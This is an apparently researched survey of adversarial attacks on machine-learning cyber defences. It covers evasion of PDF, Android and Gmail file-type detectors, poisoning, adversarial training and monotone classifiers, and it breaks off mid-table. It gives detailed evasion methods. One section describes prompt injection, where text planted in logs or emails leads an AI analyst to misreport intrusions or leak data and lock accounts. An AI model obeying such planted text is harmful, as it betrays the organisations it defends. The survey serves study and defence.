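# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning cyber defences and the safety of deployed AI systems

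## How machine learning is used in cyber defence and how it can be attacked

Organisations protect their computers with software that examines emails, files, network traffic, logins and, in factories and power plants, sensor readings. This software uses detectors, which are rules or models that judge whether any of these is part of an attack. Some detectors are rules written by people. Others are machine-learning models. To build one, engineers collect many past examples, label each one harmful or harmless, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs agree with most of the labels. Li (2024), in *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity*, finds that deep learning is applied to malicious software (malware), network intrusions, user authentication, encrypted traffic and the domain names that hijacked computers use to reach their controllers.

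Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail, and how to stop them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard vocabulary for the field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), limits the field to attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems. Wording an email so that a spam filter misjudges it is such an attack, while stealing the password to the server that runs the filter is an ordinary break-in.

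### The path of one attachment

Suppose someone emails an accounts clerk a PDF invoice that contains hidden malicious code. In a large company, the file typically has to get past several defences in turn.

The mail server starts by comparing the file with a list of signatures. A signature is a fingerprint of something defenders have already caught, often a hash, which is a short number computed from every byte of the file. Matching is fast and almost never flags an innocent file. But if the attacker changes a single byte, the hash changes and the match fails. Looser signatures that match a telltale fragment stay useful for longer, but defenders must first find the fragment.

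*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how spammers and defenders adapted to each other. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside attached images, where text filters could not read them. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images to evade both, and defenders turned to machine-learning models that used general visual features. By then attackers also had tools that generated new variants automatically, so even unskilled people could send previously unseen attacks. Security firms adopted machine learning largely to catch these new attacks.

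If no signature matches, the invoice goes to a learned classifier, which scores it on its general properties. If the score is low enough, the clerk receives the file and opens it. The next defence is the endpoint agent, security software that watches activity on the computer and can block programs or cut the machine off the network. It might detect that a PDF reader has just launched a command shell, which PDF readers rarely need to do. Endpoint agents commonly combine hand-written rules with learned models.

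The agent's alert goes to the security operations centre, the team and tools that examine an organisation's security alerts and respond to them. A human analyst may read it there. An AI analyst, a language model that reads alerts, logs or code for the team, may read it first. Some products involve people only in doubtful cases. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake pages that collect passwords) that sends pages to analysts when its models are uncertain. Other systems use automatic responses, which are actions the defence takes on a detector's verdict without human approval, such as blocking an account or isolating a machine.

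Defenders can therefore use learned models at nearly every stage. An attacker who fools the model at the mail server must still evade the endpoint agent, so success against a single classifier in an experiment does not show that an attack would get past the whole defence.

### From a file to a verdict

A classifier works on numbers, so software must first convert the PDF into numbers. A PDF consists of objects, and keywords in the file mark each object's type. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013), for example, the detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. The file becomes a list of counts, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and each count is a feature.

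The model then computes a score. In the simplest kind, a linear classifier, every feature has a weight, and the score is

$$g(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

Training chooses the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. If $g(x)$ reaches zero or more, the verdict is "malicious"; below zero it is "harmless".

Many early spam filters were of this family. They used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, write its score as

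$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)},$$

where $+$ stands for spam and $-$ for legitimate mail. The sum has one term per feature. A word that turns up more often in spam than in ordinary mail pushes the score up, and a word typical of ordinary mail pushes it down. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

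A detector can make two kinds of error. A missed attack is an attack that it judges harmless, and a false alarm is harmless activity that it judges to be an attack. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. In practice, false alarms matter most in choosing the threshold, because nearly everything a detector examines is harmless. Suppose a company receives a million attachments a day, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95 of the 100 but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will raise about 5,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alert in 54 will be real. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of detectors for Windows programs, notes that engineers often set thresholds conservatively for this reason. This makes evasion easier, because a file can look fairly suspicious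 and still pass.

### Inputs from an opponent

The inputs to a cyber-defence detector come from people who want it to fail. Ransomware makers, for example, collect no ransom if security software stops their program from running (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*). Most classifiers don't face this kind of opposition. A model that identifies birds in photographs may become less accurate as cameras change, but the birds don't change their appearance to evade it.

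Attackers who adapt to a classifier undermine the usual way of testing it. Engineers normally measure accuracy on examples held back from the training data, assuming that future inputs will resemble past ones. Many methods allow for data that drifts over time, but Dalvi and colleagues observed that these methods don't solve the problem, because here the data changes in response to the classifier. High accuracy on last year's malware is therefore weak evidence that a product will detect malware whose author has tested it against that product.

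The 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues is one of the founding works of the field. It treats spam filtering as a game in which every change to a message costs the spammer something (an email full of irrelevant words sells less) and getting past the filter earns something. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score under the filter's threshold, and gives up if those changes would cost more than they would earn. The paper assumes that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). They showed that someone who can only submit messages and observe the verdicts could still get past a linear filter at close to the lowest possible cost, with a manageable number of attempts. Attacks on training data followed in 2006. There was still some hope that more complicated, non-linear models would resist attack.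 According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), the PDF experiments of 2013 were the first to show that attacks on the finished model could defeat non-linear malware detectors, contrary to an earlier report. Around the same time, Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep networks that recognise images, and coined the term "adversarial example". Attention to the subject grew so quickly from 2014 that Biggio and Roli felt obliged to remind newer researchers that the field was already ten years old.

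### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Write $f(x)$ for the model's verdict on an input $x$, and $z$ for the alteration. Rosenberg and colleagues state the condition, in slightly different letters, as

$$f(x+z) \neq f(x), \qquad x+z \in D,$$

where $D$ is the set of inputs that count as valid. Nearly all the difficulty hides in $D$. For a photograph any combination of pixel colours is a valid picture, so researchers ask only that $z$ be small enough for a person to overlook. For malware the altered file must still run and still do its damage. If $h(x)$ stands for what the file does when somebody opens it, the attacker needs $h(x+z) = h(x)$ as well. The plus sign is loose here, since $z$ may insert, append or rewrite parts of the file.

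Keeping a change small hardly matters for a file, because nobody inspects its bytes by eye and even a small change can easily break the program. For example, replacing one system call that writes a file with one that reads a file stops the program from working. An attacker can also calculate an ideal list of feature values that no working program has. Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, which consists of possible feature values, from the problem space, which consists of real files and traffic. A problem-space attack produces a working file or real traffic. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out necessary and sufficient conditions for such attacks to exist.

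PDFs make the mapping between the two spaces unusually easy. Objects can be added to a PDF without damaging it, but removing them tends to corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues let their simulated attacker only increase keyword counts. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, half for training and half for testing, and set the threshold so that 0.5% of harmless files raised a false alarm. The attack repeatedly changes the counts in the direction that lowers the score fastest, up to a limit on added keywords. Against a linear model that direction never changes, so the attacker keeps adding the keyword that lowers the score most until it reaches its maximum count, then moves on to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection.

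Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, partly because the attack was weak. Their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the attack had no slope to follow and stalled. Adding a term that pulled the file towards the counts typical of legitimate PDFs restarted the search, and far more files evaded detection. The test was small and the models are old, but researchers have continued to overestimate defences in this way.

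### What the attacker knows

Results like these depend heavily on how much the attacker knows, so a success rate means little without that information. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system's training data, architecture and settings. Few real criminals know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks because they show the worst that could happen. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the results, which may be a numerical score or only a verdict. Recent black-box methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and might know which features the detector uses but not its weights.

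An attacker without access can also train a substitute model, design an input that fools it, and try that input on the real target. An attack transfers when an input built to fool one model also fools another that the attacker has not seen. In the PDF study, attacks built using a substitute trained on just 100 files, labelled with the target's verdicts, were only slightly less successful than attacks built with full knowledge of the target.

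The term "black-box" can overstate how little an attacker knows. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker always knows what the detector is for and must have some idea of what it examines. For example, adding code that never executes does nothing against a detector that examines only how a program behaves when it runs.

An adaptive attacker knows which countermeasures the defender has added and designs the attack around them. Vassilev and colleagues want any proposed protection to be tested against this kind of attacker, because weaker tests have a poor record. They cite one team that bypassed 10 published methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that bypassed 13 published defences. Most of that work concerned image recognition, so the results can't be used directly as failure rates for security products.

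### Routes and outcomes

Attackers can target a detector in three ways. In evasion, they alter the input to a trained detector so that it misses an attack, as with the PDFs. In poisoning, they alter the data the detector learns from so that it later makes the errors they want. In prompt injection, which is possible only when a language model reads the data, they place instructions in that data. A language model receives both its instructions and the data as text through the same channel, so it may treat a sentence planted in an email or log file as a command.

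Each route can end in a missed attack, in a false alarm, or in a harmful action by the defence itself.

| | Missed attack | False alarm | Harmful action by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altering the input** | Extra objects in a malicious PDF bring its score under the threshold | Harmless traffic that imitates an attack swamps the analysts | Forged signs of an attack lead an automatic response to isolate a healthy machine |
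| **Altering the training data** | A detector in an industrial plant learns faked sensor signals as normal and later misses a real attack | "Spam" full of everyday words teaches a filter to block ordinary mail | A detector learns to treat a necessary program as malware, and the endpoint agent blocks it |
| **Placing instructions in the data** | Text in a log file leads an AI analyst to report an intrusion as routine | Planted text leads an AI analyst to report routine activity as an intrusion | Planted text leads an AI analyst with access to tools to leak data or lock an account |

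The evidence for these entries varies. Vassilev and colleagues cite published experiments for the spam filter and the plant detector, while several entries in the right-hand column are inferred from what happens when an automatic response acts on a wrong verdict. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the property they violate. A missed attack violates integrity, because the system produces the answer the attacker wants. A flood of false alarms can make the system unusable, which violates availability. NIST also includes attacks on privacy, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. For a detector, these matter mainly because an attacker with a good copy of the model can practise on it in private.

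A wrong verdict can do more harm when the organisation has given the defence more authority to act. A filter that only labels messages can mislead people, but an endpoint agent with automatic response can wrongly cut a hospital's server off the network.

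## Changing malware so that a classifier lets it through

Unlike an altered photograph, altered malware has to keep working, but the attacker can change it as much as they like because nobody looks at the bytes. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, conclude that such an attacker is limited by the kinds of change available. Most defences with a mathematical guarantee cover only small changes, so they give little protection against altered malware.

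Programs are also harder to attack than images because a malware classifier usually works on features that other software has extracted, such as a list of the functions a program calls. No formula turns such a list back into a program, a difficulty researchers call the inverse feature-mapping problem. An image model's output varies smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker can work backwards from the output to find which pixels to change.

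### What the altered program must satisfy

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints that define a realistic problem-space attack, and presents an attack on Android malware detectors built to meet them. The main target was DREBIN, a linear classifier that checks whether an app contains each of thousands of components, such as permissions, web addresses and function calls.

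The first constraint is the set of available transformations, meaning the changes the attacker can make automatically. The Android attack only added code. The team took fragments of code from harmless apps, along with everything each fragment needed to work, and transplanted them into malware.

The altered program must also behave as the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers normally rely on tests. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty by placing the added code behind a condition that is never true. The code is in the file, so the classifier counts it, but it never runs.

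The modified file should also look plausible to an analyst who opens it. Code from real apps looks natural, but early versions of the attack tended to add too many permissions. The team therefore let each fragment add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

Finally, the attack must survive preprocessing, the automatic cleaning that may precede classification. Software that strips out unreachable code would delete the fragments this attack depends on. The team therefore wrote the never-true conditions to be hard for a program analysing the file to prove false. The 2025 journal version, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, lists "absent artifacts" in place of this constraint.

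Meeting all four has side effects. Suppose the attacker wants to add one function call that the classifier associates with harmless apps. The call needs parameters and libraries, and these have features of their own. If $z$ is the original program, $T$ the series of changes and $\varphi$ the software that extracts features, then

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $x$ is the original list of features, $\delta$ the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ the extra change that came with it. The extra change can push the suspicion score either way, so Pierazzi and colleagues threw out fragments whose total effect was to make an app look more malicious.

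They use the same reasoning to derive conditions for when an attack exists. An attack is possible only if some permitted change in the features fools the classifier. If the attacker can also produce any permitted feature change exactly, success is certain. Attackers on images can usually do this, while attackers on programs have to search for a combination of changes that comes close enough to the feature change they need.

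In tests using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, the team's search produced an evasive version of every detected malware sample except those on which the transplanting software crashed. This held even for a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Each app took a few minutes on average. However, the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. The team checked that altered apps installed and started in an emulator, but couldn't test everything the apps might do.

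### Misrouting files in Gmail

Unlike DREBIN, which is a research classifier, the model attacked in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (October 2025) was in use in Gmail. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind attacked the model that routes each file to a scanner, rather than the one that looks for malware.

Running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first compares each file with known signatures, then identifies its type and sends it to a scanner for that type. Magika, a neural network, is one of the tools that identify the type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed to find malicious PDFs, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

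Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail was using the same weights, so anyone could study an exact copy. Magika's developers had said openly that they hadn't designed it to withstand attack. Gmail added it anyway because it was more accurate than older tools on many important file types.

The researchers adapted a search method first built to find text that manipulates language models. For each byte Magika reads, the method calculates how much changing it would affect Magika's error. It then tries other values at the most influential positions, keeps the one change that brings Magika closest to a wrong answer, and repeats.

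They tested it on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. At first they ignored whether the altered files would still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify about 90% of the files, and more than half needed fewer than three changes. Some of the files were several megabytes long, but Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each, so five bytes is about 0.3% of its input. That proportion is in line with attacks on other kinds of model.

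The team then restricted changes to bytes that a file can lose without harm, such as comments in a PDF or file names inside a ZIP archive. Most common formats can be rearranged to leave over 1,000 of these bytes near the start of the file. With this restriction, changing 13 bytes gave 90% success on the seven formats tested (PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript), rather than on all 113 types. Office files needed the most changes. With no limit on the number of bytes changed, the attack succeeded on every one of the seven formats.

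These percentages count only Magika's wrong answers. To test the whole system, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, with Gmail's permission, and it arrived. But they had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that signatures wouldn't catch it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. And they altered the file to get past older tools that identify file types. The altered file opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the attacker would have to persuade the victim to restore the ending. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this with one file and give no success rate for Gmail as a whole. The test does show that a weak component can undermine a system even if it was never meant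 to detect malware.

### Keeping the production model secret

Google could stop using the published model and train a second copy with private weights, so that attackers would have only a substitute to practise on. Nasr and colleagues tested this defence, and it helped at first. An attack built on one substitute fooled the private model 35% of the time by changing ten bytes.

But an attacker can train more substitutes. Changes that fool many models at once are more likely to fool another, and with enough substitutes the attack came close to its original strength. Giving the private model a different network design, or having it read different parts of the file, slowed the attacker down but didn't solve the problem. In the second case, an attacker who trained up to 4,096 variants, each reading slightly different parts, got the success rate back above 90%. There are only so many sensible ways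 to build such a model, and a determined attacker can train substitutes for most of them.

The defence that Google adopted greatly increases the number of possibilities. Before the bytes reach the model, software scrambles them in blocks of 16 using a secret key and a single round of AES, a standard encryption method. Engineers train the model on scrambled bytes, so it still learns to recognise file types. An attacker who knows all of this but not the key can't tell how a change to the file will alter the model's input. More rounds of encryption would hide more but also destroy the patterns the model needs, and accuracy fell sharply when the team tried them. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

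Against this defence, an attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. That is a large improvement on the undefended model, where changing 13 bytes succeeded 90% of the time, although the attacker had different knowledge in the two tests. It is less clear how much the defence would hinder a real attacker. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers don't have to limit themselves to a few changed bytes, and they found that large random changes could also confuse the defended model. An attacker who submits files to the real system and learns from its responses would do better than one who relies on substitutes, and one who obtained the key could attack the model directly. The defence does achieve its purpose of removing the advantage that publishing Magika had given attackers.

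### Learning to evade from verdicts alone

An attacker can usually find out whether a model blocked a file, even if the model itself is secret. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an attacker can do with only that information. The attacker sees the target's verdict, "malicious" or "harmless", but not its weights, training data or scores.

REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step, it uses the features of a partly altered Android app to choose between adding another fragment of harmless code and submitting the app to the detector. It loses a point for each addition and each submission that the detector catches, and receives a large reward for getting past the detector. By practising on a substitute detector that the attacker has trained, REPLICANT learns a general strategy for choosing fragments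 and deciding when to submit. It can then use this strategy against the real detector with malware that was not in its training.

McFadden and colleagues tested REPLICANT on seven kinds of detector and three sets of features, in 1,764 combinations of substitute and target. REPLICANT got 78.8% of malware past the target within 20 submissions, using 7.4 on average. It succeeded 96.6% of the time when the substitute and target were of the same kind and used the same features. Its strategy transferred much better than the malware it had already altered to fool the substitute, which fooled the target only 43.3% of the time. Those samples had one attempt each, but the strategy surpassed their success rate within about three submissions on average.

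Much of this success didn't require learning. An attacker that picked fragments at random from the same collection, with the same 20 attempts, still succeeded 59.4% of the time. The best earlier attack designed for Android reached 65.2%. The team also adapted five earlier learning-based attacks on Windows detectors, and the best of these came within 5.6 percentage points of REPLICANT. So an attacker with a stock of harmless code and repeated access to the detector can succeed more than half the time, and learning adds roughly 20 percentage points over random selection.

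The researchers evaluated attacks by calculating how each code fragment would change an app's features, without rebuilding every app. This is more realistic than inventing feature values, because the fragments are real code whose effects they had computed beforehand, but it falls short of testing hundreds of thousands of working apps. However, they tested only malware that every detector caught in its original form, which should make evasion harder.

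### Training detectors on attacks

If an attack can be automated, the defender can run it too. In adversarial training, engineers attack their own detector, label the successful attacks as malicious, add them to the training data and train again. Formally, they look for settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right].$$

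Here $L$ measures how wrong the detector $f_\theta$ is about an example whose true label is $y$, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker can produce. The inner part finds the version that the detector gets most wrong, and the outer part adjusts the detector to reduce that error. How well this works depends on whether $\Delta(x)$ includes the versions that real attackers will produce.

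Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training on Magika before settling on the secret key. Training against attacks that change up to ten bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and raising the limit to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. In each case the model resisted attacks up to about the size it had trained on, but an attacker free to change more bytes succeeded almost every time.

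REPLICANT gave better results. Over 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker against each detector, this time giving the attacker full access to the detector, and added every successful attack to the training data. For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which always picks the fragment that lowers the score most. They then tested both sets of detectors against both attackers.

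| Detectors hardened with | Success of the REPLICANT attacker | Success of the Pierazzi attacker |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT attacks | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi attacks | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The Pierazzi attack tends to reuse the same few fragments, so detectors trained against it learn to resist little else. REPLICANT tries many combinations of fragments while it is learning, and a detector trained on all of them also copes fairly well with an attacker it wasn't trained against.

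The averages hide large differences between models. After the detectors were hardened with REPLICANT, the Pierazzi attacker evaded a random forest (which combines many decision trees) only 3.7% of the time, but still evaded one neural network 51.2% of the time. This fits the conclusion of *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (Bostani, 2025) that the success of adversarial training depends jointly on the features, the realism of the attacks and the flexibility of the model. Improving only one of these may achieve little.

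Hardening also made detectors somewhat worse at their ordinary job. McFadden and colleagues measured this with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector catches most malware and few of its alerts are false. In the first month after training, the average F1 was 80.4 for ordinary detectors and 74.8 for those hardened with REPLICANT. Scores fell much further over time because both malware and harmless apps changed. Averaged over three years without updates, F1 was 26.7 for ordinary detectors and 29.5 for hardened ones.

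Updating hardened detectors can make them vulnerable again. When the researchers retrained them each month on 400 newly labelled apps, the attacker's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding new attacks to each monthly update kept the rate down to 0.6%, with hardly any loss of F1. But the attacker in this test never adapted to the updates, and one that did would probably succeed more often.

The most serious weakness appeared when the attacker could use code fragments that had been left out of the hardening. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the available fragments. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could also use the other half succeeded 91.3% of the time. Real attackers can collect new harmless code whenever they like, so a low evasion rate after adversarial training is weak evidence of robustness unless the test includes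 changes that the defender hadn't thought of.

Defences against altered malware also require extra computation. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) reports that adversarial training on raw program files takes 8 to 12 times as long as ordinary training. Smoothing, a family of defences that combines verdicts on several altered versions of a file, multiplies the computation needed by 4 to 22. The paper proposes an alternative that adds 76%, but it was tested on altered feature values and not on working malware, so its value against real files is uncertain.

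### Monotone classifiers

Another approach is to design the detector so that added content can't help the attacker, whatever it is. In a monotone classifier, increasing a feature can never lower the suspicion score $f$:

$$x_i \le x'_i \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

For a linear classifier, this means that no weight may be negative.

Suppose a detector flags any phone app that scores 3 or more. Reading text messages adds 3 points, and downloading extra code adds 2. Each common harmless component, such as a calendar or a photo gallery, subtracts 1. A monotone version of the detector keeps the positive weights and sets the negative ones to zero.

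| App | Ordinary detector | Monotone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that reads messages and downloads code | 3 + 2 = 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| The same malware with three harmless components added | 5 − 3 = 2, passes | 5, flagged |
| A legitimate message-backup app that does both, with the same three components | 5 − 3 = 2, passes | 5, false alarm |

The attack on the ordinary detector works because harmless components cancel out the evidence of malice. Nothing can cancel it in the monotone detector, so the attacker could add a thousand components and still score 5. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the monotone detector also flags the harmless backup app. The app has exactly the same features as the padded malware, so no detector using these features can tell them apart, and the ordinary detector lets both through. Raising the monotone detector's threshold above 5 would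 remove the false alarm, but it would then miss the malware even without padding.

Gimenez and colleagues prove in general that if the attacker's changes can only increase feature values, and the classifier is monotone, then no series of those changes can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one. They also prove a converse, that any detector that withstands a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably processed features.

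A monotone detector needs features that additions to a file can only raise, and these are hard to find. Many standard features can fall when an attacker adds content. One example is the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value. If 200 of 1,000 bytes have that value, the share is 20%, and adding 1,000 other bytes reduces it to 10%. Gimenez and colleagues tested detectors on EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs that includes shares of this kind. Ready-made attacks got 26.5% of samples past a monotone detector and 25% past an ordinary detector of the same type.

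They then chose 40 features that are hard for an attacker to reduce. No attack got past the monotone detector, but it became much worse at separating malware from harmless files. The chance that it would rank a random malicious file above a random harmless one was 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary version. Attacks evaded the ordinary version only 1% of the time with these features, so most of the protection came from choosing better features, and the monotone rule only lowered evasion from 1% to zero. There is still a case for the monotone rule, because the test used eight existing attacks with a minute each, and a more patient attacker might do better against the ordinary detector. The monotone detector's mathematical guarantee holds for any attacker who can only raise the 40 features.

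In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) reduced this drawback with a different design. Their detector, MalSets, converts each component of an Android app into a list of 200 numbers and keeps only the largest number at each position across all components. Its score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights. Adding a component can never lower a maximum, so it can't lower the score. Both the maxima and the restriction on weights are necessary. When the researchers kept the maxima but allowed negative weights, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector still succeeded 96.5% of the time by raising the values at positions that indicate harmless apps.

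MalSets also processes the name of every component with a general text model. Older detectors ignore any name outside a list fixed during training, which is a serious handicap when 85% of the distinct names in the test period hadn't appeared in the training year. Including every name also helps with the backup app problem. With a fixed list of 10,000 names, 32% of malware had no features that would set it apart from some harmless app in this way, compared with 3% when every name was included.

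None of five attackers got a detected sample past MalSets, although they could add up to 100 code fragments to each app and one knew the model completely. MalSets' F1 over 30 months, with monthly updates, was 38.4. The same design without the monotone rule scored 48.1, so the guarantee reduced performance by about a fifth. An earlier monotone model based on decision trees lost 37% of its performance, and a standard neural network that the team made monotone for comparison lost 65%. All of these scores are low because detecting new Android malware over several years is hard even without attacks.

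Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common such attacks are. When Herzog and colleagues attacked every malicious app and included the altered apps in the monthly updates, the unconstrained design's score fell from 48.1 to between 30.3 and 36.7, depending on how far the attacker went. MalSets stayed at 38.4, so it would be slightly better against constant padding attacks. A defender who expects few attacks would catch more malware without it.

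The guarantee covers only additions. In the example above, malware that hides that it reads text messages drops from 5 points to 2 and passes the monotone detector too. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can remove or disguise features in practice, but they did not test such attacks. Replacing one function call with an equivalent one has a similar effect, because it lowers the count for the first call. Gimenez and colleagues partly solved this problem with a system that learns from examples of attacks which features to combine, so that it counts both calls together. The system resisted 96% of attacks with little loss of accuracy, but it handles only the substitutions in its examples, so it has the same weakness as adversarial training.

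## Whether evasion is practical for real attackers

Researchers built the attacks described so far, often knowing more about the detector than a criminal would. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by academics and staff at Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence, is the best-known argument that criminals work differently. It argues that attackers mostly get past machine-learning defences with guesswork and simple tricks. A gradient shows how fast a model's score changes as each feature changes. Researchers used gradients in the 2013 PDF experiments to choose what to alter, and Nasr and colleagues used them against Gmail's file-type model.

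Apruzzese and colleagues make an economic argument. They accept that gradient attacks can work, but they expect attackers to choose the cheapest effective method, and they want defenders to spend first on the most likely attacks.

### What phishers do

Their main evidence comes from a commercial detector that examines images of web pages for signs of phishing. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them with confidence. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were hard to classify for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo.

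The attackers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, sometimes several on the same page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Phishers have used such methods for decades against software that reads text from images.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how anyone made these pages. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure. The detector would have confidently labelled a well-optimised page harmless, and no analyst would have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that optimised attacks are absent. A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, returned only two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning" out of more than 1,600. These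 counts may also leave out successful attacks, because a company may never learn why its detector missed one.

The paper also explains why a successful attack on one model may achieve little. A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast. Only the fourth examines the content, where the deep-learning models that researchers like to attack are most useful. A blocked spammer doesn't find out which layer was responsible. Each spam post earns very little, so spammers have to post in bulk, which makes them easier for the earlier layers to catch.

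Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a public exchange in July 2022 that calculating an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no shared trait to give them away. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, who co-wrote the PDF study, replied that researchers had set out to show that some detector designs were much less secure than others, not to beat a whole antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, because Berlin was talking about mass attacks and researchers usually study subtle ones. An attacker who needs to get a single file through once doesn't need the variety that Berlin described.

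Competitions show that skilled attackers can evade detectors without access to their gradients. In 2021, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could see the detectors' scores but not their inner workings. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two people who finished on the last of the 42 days, needed only 320 queries. One person working alone came third with 608 queries in 12 days, and the fourth team, which had probably automated its attack, used 9,982. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but the winners' attack, which used the fewest, may well have taken the most work. In a 2020 malware contest, the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector, mainly by hiding the malware inside other programs.

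Published research is little help in judging how common such attacks are. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or on defences against them, at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their experiments and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Reported real cases can also mislead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews examples mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and points out that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who else would have a motive to do the same.

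### One network flow, worked through

The sceptics have a stronger case on network traffic. Network intrusion detectors often classify flows, which are the series of packets that two computers exchange over one connection. The attacker controls the packets they send, but the model takes as input statistics calculated from those packets, and many of these statistics can't change independently of each other.

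Slowloris, for example, is an attack that ties up a web server by opening many connections and sending just enough on each to keep it open. Suppose that on one connection the attacker sends $n = 13$ packets with an average size of $s = 100$ bytes and an average gap of $g = 25$ seconds. The duration $D$, total bytes $B$ and bytes per second $R$ then follow:

$$D = (n-1)g = 300, \qquad B = ns = 1{,}300, \qquad R = \frac{B}{D} \approx 4.3.$$

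Suppose also that this low rate raises the detector's suspicion score, and that a gradient calculation shows that doubling $R$ alone would lower it. No such flow can exist, because 1,300 bytes in 300 seconds is always 4.3 bytes per second. To change $R$, the attacker has to change the packets, which changes other features too.

| Feature | Original | Larger packets | Shorter gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
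| Packets sent (attacker chooses) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Average size (attacker chooses) | 100 bytes | 200 bytes | 100 bytes |
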